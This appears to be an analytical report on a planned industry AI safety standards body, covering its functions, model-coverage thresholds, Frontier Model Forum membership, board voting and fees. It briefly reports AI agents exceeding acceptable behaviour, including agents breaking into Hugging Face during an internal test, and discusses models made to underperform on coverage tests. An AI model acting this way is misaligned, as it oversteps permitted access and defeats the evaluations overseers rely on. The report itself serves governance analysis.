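Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei published his call for a slower pace, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. His essay therefore did not start the project, though it probably made it easier to discuss in public. Three days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed the talks and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. This confirmation is the strongest evidence of the talks, because a company gave it openly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favor of industry-wide collaboration the same day, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

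The name, the candidates, the functions and the absence of government oversight come from The Information's later report of 24 September. Its unnamed sources said the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

By then the working group was discussing who should be chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 lists four people whose names had come up for leading posts:

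- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor

The group seems to have wanted someone policymakers in Washington would listen to, and to have been open to either party. For scientific adviser it considered Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano. Both know the subject well, but either appointment would raise questions about independence. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit. METR might one day want the Standards Authority to accredit it as an auditor. The working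 group had not yet approached some of the people on the list, and others may have dropped out of consideration since.

The planned Standards Authority would have four functions. It would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made, and accredit independent auditors and auditing firms.

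The work on existing promises may be the most useful of these. Developers have signed many commitments whose wording lets each developer decide what counts as keeping them, and a shared interpretation would at least make a breach recognizable. The work would also be cheap, because it doesn't require a laboratory.

The incident rules will be harder to write. Fladgate cite a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. If members had to report every case, the important ones would be hard to find, but if each company chose which were serious, the reports would mostly reflect how frank that company was. The rules need a definition of a serious incident that two companies would apply the same way, and nobody has published a draft of one.

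The working group had not settled whether the body should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI. CAISI already does some testing, but several members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests, and some wanted to supplement its evaluations. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, although the standards could cover their models later if those models became capable enough. It had not decided how a company would join the body.

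By 4 December 2026, no reliable source had reported a launch, charter or appointment, or confirmed an online aggregator's claim in October that the companies had formally established the body. The target launch date has not passed, so the lack of news could mean either that the project has stalled or that lawyers are still working on it. The Forum took well over a year after its announcement to develop its own documents, and it had far less to settle.

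### Proposal, model and plan compared

The table compares Hassabis's proposal, FINRA and the plan as reported in September 2026.

| | Hassabis's proposal | FINRA | Standards Authority as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising agency | Federal oversight; agency not named | SEC | None |
| Basis in law | Not specified | Securities Exchange Act | None reported |
| Participation | Voluntary at first; later a condition of selling in the US | Compulsory for nearly all brokers serving the public | Not compulsory; terms of membership undecided (李) |
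| Rules | The body develops the tests, at first with the developers' advice | FINRA drafts; the SEC approves most rules | The body sets standards; procedure not reported |
| Checks | The body tests models with federal agencies | FINRA's staff examine firms | Support for outside tests; own testing undecided (李) |
| Penalties | Exclusion from the US market, once passing is mandatory | Censure, fine, suspension, expulsion | Not set out (Stan) |
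| Appeals | Not covered | Internal council, SEC, federal court | Not reported |
| Board | Majority independent (Axios) | More public than industry governors | Not reported |
| Money | Mostly from industry | Members' fees | Not reported |
| Start | Ideally before the end of 2026 (Axios) | 1939; present form since 2007 | End of 2026 or early 2027 (The Information) |

Most of the other differences arise because the Standards Authority has no supervising agency and companies have no duty to join. A member that dislikes a penalty can leave and keep selling its models, so the body has to limit penalties to what members will tolerate. Without an agency above the body, a company that thinks the rules are unfair can appeal only, perhaps, to a court. Calling the Standards Authority a FINRA for AI therefore implies powers that, on present reports, it won't have. It resembles the brokers' association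 before 1983, when firms could stay out, except that even then the SEC supervised both the association and the brokers outside it.

This could change if the White House meant what it reportedly told the companies, that they should agree on standards before the government went further. The Standards Authority may then be only a first stage, and an agency could adopt its standards later. Hassabis's plan also started with voluntary review, but it included federal oversight from the first day, so the government would be watching while the companies and the body wrote the rules that might later become law.

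### The founders' reasons and the doubts

eNCA report the reasons Altman gave in public. He wanted companies to coordinate so that they "have enough time to do this safely", and he acknowledged that people become frightened when they suspect that some developer will "not do the right thing". He also considered accidents unavoidable with any new technology, and thought that reporting them openly and learning from them quickly might prevent the catastrophic ones. These are decent arguments for shared standards and incident reports. They don't explain why the body should lack a supervisor, and OpenAI had reportedly wanted one until the White House draft failed.

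Some competitors distrust the idea. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Hassabis's proposal partly addressed this objection with independent directors and open-source seats, though the Exchange Act's condition on competition would have addressed it better. Nothing reported so far about the Standards Authority includes either safeguard, so the objection applies more strongly to the plan than to the proposal behind it.

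Others think no industry body can do this job. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that tech leaders could not be trusted to honor such pledges and called for binding international rules, and Stan notes that Bill Gates also considered self-regulation insufficient. In the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls...* (2026), David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said of the White House Accord, "This is no substitute for hard law". He added that only weeks now separate one generation of models from the next. That speed can also support using a private body, which might at least keep its tests up to date, since Congress does not legislate in weeks. But this supports having a private body do the technical work, and doesn't show that it should also decide what happens to a company that fails.

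The field may not need another organization, since all three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. 李 explains that the new body is meant to carry out its decisions more effectively and take a direct part in testing and evaluation. The three could have tried to give the Forum those powers instead. But they hold only half of its six board seats, so under simple majority voting they would need the support of Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has argued publicly against coordination. No one has reported this as their motive, but it would explain why companies that want a stricter body might find it easier to start a new one. However, a body of willing companies leaves out the ones whose conduct the others may worry about most.

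Fladgate report that Elon Musk proposed an alternative, in which competing developers would test one another's models before release. This would need hardly any organization. Competitors have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them and would get an early look at a rival's product. Someone neutral would therefore still have to set the terms and settle disputes.

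The White House Accord has started to address some of the same issues. Officials met its signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they agreed on. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Meta and Nvidia are among the signatories, so the Accord loosely binds the two companies whose chiefs reportedly helped to stop the federal regulator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. If they keep to the dates, they will probably have chosen their auditors before the Standards Authority has accredited any, and the new body will then have to approve its own founders' choices or ask them to choose again.

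## Deciding which models and developers are covered

The White House Accord covers the companies that signed it. A body meant to cover every frontier developer needs a rule for identifying them. The rule can compare a model with its rivals, require a minimum score, or use something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training or the company's revenue. Small changes to any of these rules can include or exclude companies as large as Google and Meta.

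### Comparing a model with its rivals

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a developer needs a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on a range of benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. This threshold rises without a vote as newer models reach 12 months of deployment.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows the threshold for coverage on a given day. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. On 4 December 2026, the models that count as old are those released by 4 December 2025. The best of them is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scores 153.06, so any general-purpose model with a higher score qualifies. The highest score known as of 4 December 2026 was about 167, which Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September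 2026.

The scores of the models in the Forum's frontier therefore spanned about 14 points. A 12-month window should produce roughly that range, because the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The table applies this test to each developer's best-scoring model among releases up to 2 August 2026. Releases after that date cannot raise the line yet, because none of them is a year old, but they can put a developer over it. The fifth column uses the line for 11 December, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (which scored 155.07) turns 12 months old.

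| Developer | Best model to 2 August 2026 | Score | Passes on 4 December | Passes on 11 December | Joint arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | Yes | Yes | Forum, Accord |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | Yes | Yes | Forum, Accord |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.61 | Yes | No | Forum, Accord |
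| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | 154.35 | Yes | No | Neither |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.33 | Yes | No | Forum, Accord |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.90 | Yes | No | Accord, through SpaceX |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.02 | No | No | Neither |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.11 | No | No | Accord |

Eight developers pass on 4 December, but on these scores only four would still pass a week later. Google and the other three that would fail may well have newer models that meet the higher threshold. Still, a developer that releases a strong model once a year could move in and out of the definition without any change on its part.

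The result for 11 December also depends on what "widely deployed" means, and the Forum's definition sets no minimum number of users. GPT-5.2 Pro is more expensive and presumably has far fewer users than ordinary GPT-5.2, which came out the same day and scored 153.31. If the Pro version does not count as widely deployed, the threshold barely changes and all eight developers still qualify.

Measurement error is about as large as these differences. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.28 to 155.05, so Z.ai's model may actually be better than Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI's may be worse. Scores also differ between editions of the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, almost a point higher.

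A single index only approximates the range of tests in the Forum's definition. A model that falls short overall might still beat every older model at finding software vulnerabilities, and the definition's wording seems to let it qualify on that basis. The list also has gaps. Its latest entries for Microsoft and Amazon, both Forum members, date from December 2024 and score far below the cutoff, probably more because of which models Epoch has tested than because of what the two companies can build.

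A larger problem is that a model's rank doesn't show how dangerous it is. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best model in the world in August 2025, and by December 2026 it was below the line, although its abilities hadn't changed. If a model released in 2026 could help someone build a biological weapon, an equally capable model released in 2028 might not count as frontier. The test also gives an odd result when progress stops. If nobody beat the leading model for a year, it would be the only one left in the definition.

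The test suits the Forum, which wants a wide membership, but it would be a poor way to decide who has to submit to safety checks.

### Setting a score to reach

The benchmark thresholds Hassabis proposed can match danger more closely than a ranking does, because the standards body can set them at the level where a model starts to give real help with, for example, a cyberattack. A model that reaches that level stays covered even when better models appear.

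A fixed score threshold soon covers many more models. A threshold of 155 on Epoch's index would have covered two models at the end of February 2026, both from OpenAI, and 16 models from four developers by 2 August. Within a few more years, it would probably also cover models built by students.

The regular updates that Hassabis wants could mean replacing a test that every model now passes with a harder one for the same danger, or raising the required score as models improve. Raising the score would make the test relative again, and models that were dangerous enough to check last year would no longer be covered.

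Developers' incentives would also change over time. While review is voluntary, a company just below the threshold might try to raise its score for the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab". Once developers must pass the review to sell in the United States, that company would have a reason to stay below the threshold. Secret test questions stop a developer from training on the answers, but not from submitting a model made to underperform.

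Another option is to measure models against human ability. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a republished Axios article, reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in a memo on 30 November 2026 for shared limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to humans. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Human ability is a steadier reference point than last year's models, but a system can be far ahead of people in mathematics and behind them at running a small business, so someone would have to decide which abilities count.

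### Counting compute and revenue

State laws mostly decide which models and developers to cover without judging capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) counts a model as frontier if training it, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

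New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training. It later amended the law to follow California's revenue test. Illinois took up California's general approach in SB 315. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the choices California still faces in implementing it, even though the statute sets numerical thresholds. Tam, in *United States*, advises companies to check whether the frontier AI laws cover their operations.

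The main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas they can't run benchmarks until the model exists. Compute is also hard to fake by having a model underperform.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep learning to get more capability from less compute. The start-up Thinking Machines released two models on 15 July 2026, and Inkling-Small scored 150.17 on Epoch's index against 148.73 for Inkling. DeepSeek's V4 Flash 0731 beat the V4-Pro model of three months earlier by about five points. This evidence is indirect, because the product names suggest smaller models but do not show how much compute went into them. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of the capability with a fraction of the compute.

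A revenue test does not measure what a model can do, since a laboratory funded by investors could train the world's most capable model while earning almost nothing. The argument for the test is that audits and risk assessments cost a small company about as much as a large one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, made this point against the rules that Dario Amodei proposed to Congress. He called them "regulatory capture" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Ya Libnan also notes that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customize until few guardrails remain.

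A revenue threshold protects the companies Sacks worries about, but only by leaving that danger unaddressed. It would make more sense to use revenue to decide how much paperwork a developer must file, and capability to decide whether anyone tests its model.

### Models that stay inside the company

The public may never see the most capable models. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, according to the same Axios article. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

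In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR tracked the company's progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR's figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models, as Globaia explains. Any coverage threshold based on public scores is therefore somewhat out of date.

Read literally, the Forum's definition includes internal models, because it requires the older models in the comparison to be widely deployed but not the model being tested. In practice, only the developer can run the comparison on an internal model, and it can choose not to report the result. Compute thresholds work better for internal models, since a training run uses the same number of operations whether or not the company sells the resulting model.

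The review Hassabis proposes would happen just before release, so it would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. His proposal partly makes up for this because the "Frontier Lab" label applies to the whole organization, and the security practices that come with it would also protect unreleased models. This remedy does not help with a laboratory that has never released anything.

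Amodei's proposals to Congress address internal use. They include a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Such a rule can work only if coverage begins by the time training ends.

### Open models and foreign developers

The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are good enough to count as frontier under the Forum's test. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its open-weight Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.33. OpenAI had passed that level with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind, within the Forum's 12-month limit. The Forum could not fairly reject Moonshot on capability, though Moonshot would still have to meet the other admission criteria.

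Chinese developers are usually close enough to American ones to pass the Forum's test. Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The leading Chinese developer passes the test at the average gap but fails it at the largest.

Once Hassabis's framework became mandatory, it would apply to foreign developers that want access to the US market, much as Australia's planned law would apply to companies that want to operate there. This gives a government some leverage over a foreign company that sells subscriptions, but much less over one that puts its model online for free, because users can download the model without the developer doing any business in the country. The rule would then have to cover the websites and cloud companies that host the model.

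Fine-tuning can make it unclear who counts as the developer. If a hospital downloads Kimi K3 and lightly fine-tunes it to summarize patient records, its version will probably still score above the threshold. A test based only on the model would then make the hospital a frontier developer. SB 53 might do the same, depending on how regulators read its provision that later fine-tuning counts toward total compute, though its revenue test would exempt a small hospital from the heavier duties.

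Someone else could use the same amount of training to remove the model's refusal to write malware. Compute, revenue and general capability scores would not distinguish this person from the hospital. A workable rule would leave responsibility with the original developer unless a later change removes safeguards or adds a dangerous ability. This would require tests that detect such changes, but there would be far too many modified models to test them all.

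### Meta and the first round

李 reports that the planners of the Standards Authority expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round. Capability alone doesn't easily explain this. Among models released by early August, Google's best was only 0.28 points ahead of Meta's on Epoch's index, far less than the margin of error, and Kimi K3 was ahead of both. No sensible cutoff based on those scores would include Google's model and exclude the other two models. Google's later Gemini 4 may have opened a clear gap, and the founders may have in mind unreleased models or tests for particular dangers.

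Meta may also not want to take part. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. A voluntary body cannot test an unreleased model if its owner refuses to hand it over, but it could download an open-weight model on the day of release and test it without asking anyone. Leaving open models out of the first round would exclude the assessments that need the least cooperation.

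### Who gains from moving the line

The Forum, which its member companies oversee, chose its own definition. California's legislature sets the numerical thresholds, and the state's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027. The Standards Authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so its founders could decide whether their competitors are covered. Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026) raises the possibility that only the three founders will be able to meet the resulting standards.

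Whether a company gains from being exempt depends on what coverage brings. If it mainly brings delay, a high threshold for coverage helps the companies just below it, which can release at once while the leaders wait for reviewers. The founders would then be accepting a delay that Meta and Moonshot avoid, which doesn't fit the suspicion that the founders are trying to keep competitors out. But if customers or insurers start to insist on models that have passed an assessment, a developer outside the first round loses sales because it has no result to show.

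The founders could also gain an advantage from joining first. They would write the tests around their own models and procedures, and a developer that crossed the threshold a year later would have to meet standards it had no part in writing. Open-source developers would have particular trouble if those standards assumed that a company can switch a model off or monitor its users, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. Letting these developers help draft the standards before their models need assessment would remove much of this problem, and the founders would give up little beyond some control over the text.

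## Members, board seats, votes and fees

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a developer must have a good enough model and meet the Forum's other conditions. Once it joins, its influence depends on how many votes its competitors hold and how much the Forum relies on its money.

### Getting into the Forum

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must first give evidence that it has the expertise and resources "to develop or deploy at scale" frontier models. Because an applicant need not develop models itself, a cloud company that runs other developers' models for its customers seems to qualify, and a bank that has built one into its services could at least argue that it does.

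The applicant must then show a record on safety. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews can delay or suspend deployment. It must also support safety research, including outside evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

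The condition on reviews could cost a company the most, because a delayed launch loses sales. But "may" requires only that reviewers can hold a model back, so a company whose reviewers have never done so could still qualify. The condition also covers only deployment, so a company could meet it without any procedure for halting a training run or an internal test, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The condition on outside evaluation sets no minimum, so paying for one study a year might be enough.

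Anyone can check the public acknowledgment and the guidelines. The evidence for the other conditions goes to the Forum, which doesn't publish it.

Members must also take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and support its safety work financially for at least three years.

The Forum has not said publicly who judges applicants. The board probably does, in which case a company has to persuade its competitors that its safety reviews are good enough. The executive director could protect the applicant's secrets by handling the evidence and giving the board only a summary, but the competitors would still make the decision.

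Amazon and Meta are the only companies known to have joined the four founders. When they did, the Frontier Model Forum said they had been "required to show that they are actively building toward or deploying frontier AI models". That requirement is easier to meet than proving the ability to build such models, since a company could work toward one for years before it can build one. Either the Forum relaxed its test or the announcement was a loose paraphrase of it.

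Of the eight developers that passed the Forum's capability comparison on 4 December 2026, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not known to be members. Outsiders can't tell whether any of them applied. The Forum would be using its membership criteria as intended if it rejected a developer for having no safety guidelines, but abusing them if its members just wanted to keep out a rival. If the Forum published its refusals and the reasons for them, perhaps with the applicant's consent, outsiders could tell which had happened.

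### Who sits on the board

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page names Chris Meserole as executive director, under an operating board of representatives from the member companies. The directors' names and job titles come from the Forum's annual report. The last column gives an interpretation of each title.

| Company | Director | Job title | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML | Unclear |
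| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs | Policy |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind | Policy |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director AI Policy and Governance | Policy |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer | Closest to safety |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy | Policy |

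At least four of the six work in policy. Only Crampton's title suggests responsibility for how a company builds its products, and nobody on the list appears to run safety tests.

A board of policy staff is reasonable for an organization that publishes advice. The technical knowledge comes from elsewhere, such as a working group where biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies discuss tests and safeguards. Policy staff also know what their employers will agree to, which saves time.

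Heads of public affairs would make a weak board for a body that could tell a member to hold back a model. They are more likely to know how that decision will look in Washington than whether the test behind it was sound. They would probably also have to call someone more senior before voting.

### What a vote is worth

Each Forum member appoints one director, but the Forum has not published the majorities its board needs to make decisions. The numbers below are therefore illustrative and are not the actual rules of any body.

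Suppose six companies have one vote each and a decision needs more than half of the votes. Four votes pass it, so any three companies can block it. Requiring a two-thirds majority would make no difference, because two-thirds of six is also four.

If seven independent directors join the six company directors, the board has 13 members and a simple majority is seven. The independents can then outvote the companies, but only if all seven attend and agree. If one sides with the companies, the companies win by seven votes to six. Winning over that one director is much easier if the companies choose the independents or decide whether to reappoint them.

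If the rules require two-thirds, a board of seven independents and six companies needs nine votes to make a decision. The independents then need two companies to vote with them, and any five companies can block a decision because only eight votes remain. With six companies on the board, there would have to be 12 independents for them to reach two-thirds on their own.

A body could truthfully advertise an independent board majority while its members kept a veto over the decisions they cared about most, such as expelling one of them. Readers can check for such a veto in the list of decisions that need more than a simple majority. The split of board seats matters less at FINRA, because FINRA also answers to the SEC.

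The same arithmetic would apply to the Standards Authority, although nobody has reported how many seats it will have. If its three founders took one seat each, four independents would outnumber them, and six could reach two-thirds of the votes without them.

Votes are also less useful to directors who don't understand what they are voting on. Company directors can ask their own engineers about a proposed test, but a professor who serves as an independent director one day a month has to rely on the body's staff. Independent directors need their own advisers, or at least the right to see the evidence behind a proposal, to do more than choose between the companies' accounts of it.

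### What members pay

The Forum has not published its fee per member, but its revenue fits a flat fee of $500,000. Four founders paying that amount would bring in $2 million, the first year's revenue, and six members would bring in $3 million, the second year's. Both totals look rounded, so the match may be a coincidence.

Programs accounted for 55% of the Forum's spending in one of those years and 61% in the other. Administration accounted for most of the rest, at 35% to 42% of spending. That share would look high for a large charity, but a small organization has to pay for lawyers and accounting however few programs it runs.

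The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages, received money from the founding companies, three philanthropic foundations and Jaan Tallinn, an individual donor. Its first round gave 12 recipients a total of $4 million, twice the Forum's own revenue in its first year. None of the outside donors has a seat on the Forum's board.

A body that tests models itself would cost far more. If industry pays most of the bill, as Hassabis expected, the split between members matters a good deal. The table shows a hypothetical body with six members and a budget of $60 million a year. The flat fee is the same for every member, the scaled fee scales with each member's revenue from AI, and the capped fee also scales with that revenue but is limited to a quarter of the budget per member.

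| Member | AI revenue | Flat fee | Scaled fee | Capped fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $10 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| B | $30 billion | $10 million | $18 million | $15 million |
| C | $10 billion | $10 million | $6 million | $15 million |
| D | $5 billion | $10 million | $3 million | $7.5 million |
| E | $4 billion | $10 million | $2.4 million | $6 million |
| F | $1 billion | $10 million | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |

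The flat fee costs F 1% of its revenue and A only 0.02%. A startup with $20 million in revenue would have to spend half of it on membership, so a flat fee at this level would keep small developers out even without a rule against them. The scaled fee solves that problem, but A then pays half the budget. If A left, the body would have to dismiss perhaps half its staff, whereas under the flat fee it would lose a sixth of its income.

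The cap limits the loss from A's departure to a quarter of the budget, but the other members have to cover it. C's fee rises from $6 million to $15 million, the same as a company five times its size pays.

Revenue from AI is also hard to measure. Google uses AI in products that earn money through advertising, and two accountants could give quite different figures for how much of that money counts as AI revenue. A fee based on total revenue would be easier to calculate but would charge Google and Microsoft for businesses unrelated to frontier models.

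A fee based on the computing power a developer uses would match the cost of testing more closely, since a company that trains more models usually has more to test. It would also apply to a laboratory that spends heavily but sells nothing. But developers treat how much computing power they use as a trade secret and would have a reason to understate it, so someone other than a competitor would have to collect and check the figures.

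A body that depends on one payer may decide differently even if nobody threatens it. Suppose the staff find that member A's new model fails a test, and they know that A pays half their salaries and can leave. They may run the test again, consult A about the wording and delay publication, and each step can look like ordinary care. They are less likely to rerun the test for a member that pays 1% of the budget.

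Long funding commitments weaken this pressure, because A would still have to pay after an unwelcome result. The Forum's three-year minimum helps, but only until the last year of the term, when every member can reconsider. Staggering the terms would keep several members from reaching that point together. Members could also pay a year ahead into a reserve, giving the staff time to find other funding. Above all, votes should not depend on fees, because A, which pays half the total under the scaled fee, would then hold half the votes.

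Recusal, where a director steps aside from a decision, works for cases about a single company. If a board with one director from each of six companies has to decide whether company A broke a rule, A's director leaves and the other five vote. Those five represent A's competitors and may want to find against it, so independent directors are useful here too. Recusal doesn't work for general rules, such as one on testing, because every company has a stake in them and nobody would be left to vote.

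An evaluator on the body's staff who hopes to work for A next year has a reason to be lenient with A's model. A waiting period before moving to a member company would reduce this temptation, and a similar period before moving the other way would stop new staff from assessing models they had just helped to build. But few people can do this work and the companies pay well, so a long ban might leave the body unable to hire good people. A ban of a year or two for those who decide results, with shorter limits for other staff, would probably be a workable compromise.

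### Gomez's cartel objection

Aidan Gomez of Cohere made his "cartel" accusation on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he objects that a few dominant companies would both write the rules and decide how fast the technology progresses. He uses history to justify the word "cartel".

His first example is the credit rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC designated three agencies whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, and by his account it never published criteria for how another could qualify. There were still only three 25 years later. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies later gave top ratings to securities based on subprime mortgages.

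Gomez's example fits the Standards Authority's plan to accredit auditors better than it fits the Forum. Members of the Forum pay into a shared fund, so none of them pays for its own grade. The Forum also publishes its admission criteria, though it does not disclose who applies them. If each developer pays an auditor it chooses from a short list that the leading developers control, the Standards Authority's plan will have both of the faults Gomez describes.

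Gomez's second example is the European car industry, which lobbied for an exemption from competition rules in 1985. Manufacturers argued that they needed to control who sold and serviced their cars, because cars were complex machines on which lives depended. AI developers could make the same argument about safety tests, with some justification, because few outsiders have worked with the strongest models. Their expertise is a reason to ask them for advice, but they can give it without having a vote.

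Cohere's systems run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defense ministries, and Gomez worries that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defenses are improving. He also has a commercial interest, because strict rules written by larger competitors could raise Cohere's costs. He sees much the same kind of interest in the companies he criticizes, though having it doesn't make his argument wrong.

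As an alternative to self-regulation, Cohere's CEO wants the public and governments to lead, in consultation with industry, and to coordinate globally. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he set this out at an investment summit in Toronto on 15 September and praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation. Trump is an awkward ally for his case because, as The Straits Times notes, he had called warnings about AI risks "hoaxes", and two weeks after the summit the Accord relied on companies to police themselves.

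The founders of the Standards Authority are not known to have answered Gomez directly. The closest thing to a reply is Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, which would let companies agree to slow down together. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* presents this request alongside Gomez's objection and David Sacks's argument that any laboratory can slow down without anyone's approval.

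Sacks is right that a company can act alone, but one that keeps doing so falls behind its rivals. That gives developers a reason to make an agreement, but it doesn't answer Gomez's question. Competition authorities would have to decide whether the agreement was legally a cartel, and even a lawful agreement could leave all the decisions to three companies.

If the founders adopt the board Hassabis proposed, Gomez can still object to how they choose the independent board members, but he will find it much harder to call the body a cartel.

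### Interests without a seat

Open-source developers have the most obvious claim to a seat, because the standards may assume controls these developers cannot apply. The Forum's members include Meta, which said on joining that it was committed to a "safer and open AI ecosystem". Nick Clegg, who made that statement as Meta's head of global affairs, has since left the company, and Stan counts him among the critics of industry self-policing. Even a company that releases open models cannot really speak for a small team that adapts them, because the team may have no revenue to pay a fee and no lawyer to read a draft standard.

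*Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that a group of companies that use AI launched America's AI Deployer Council on 19 November 2026. The companies were FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. In an open letter, they complained that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy.

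John Bailey, an adviser to the council, gave the example that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. An airline could therefore keep running a model in its scheduling system after the developer and the government knew about a fault. He also worried that when a developer suddenly shuts down a model to deal with a safety problem, a company that has built the model into a critical system may face a new danger.

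The first of these two concerns would give a director from the council a reason to vote for wider incident reports, but the second would be a reason to resist the quick shutdowns that developers promised in the Paris call. A rule requiring advance notice where possible, and a tested fallback where it isn't, might satisfy both. Developers are unlikely to think of the details by themselves, since they don't know how a hospital or a railway uses their models.

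The council also wants to persuade a sceptical public of AI's benefits, so its interest is partly promotional. Its members also have bargaining power. JPMorgan can require a developer by contract to report incidents, which a small business on a monthly subscription cannot do.

Another group has been forming since July 2026, according to CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, is expanding the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure and reaching out to over 40 companies in finance, energy, water, transport and other industries. They plan to compare how they use AI and what safeguards they need, and to work with the Trump administration. Both groups are focused on lobbying Washington, and neither is reported to have asked for seats on the Forum or the Standards Authority. If an industry body sets the standards, they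 may need to lobby that body instead.

No published plan for either body reserves a seat for workers. Laboratory employees often learn of safety problems first. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, and Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, both warned publicly after leaving. A director elected by the companies' safety staff could raise such concerns earlier, provided the companies could not dismiss the director for doing so. Workers elsewhere worry more about losing their jobs. The Forum asks applicants to support studies of AI's effects on society, but its own work concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks, so a union representative might find little relevant to vote on.

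The public is the hardest group to represent, because no organization can claim to speak for all of it. At a G7 meeting, AI companies proposed that governments share some oversight with them through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the proposal, provided that governments and civil society help set the standards and that the standards are enforceable. The Forum consults outside experts and civil society but gives them no votes, and its annual report does not mention the advisory board promised in 2023.

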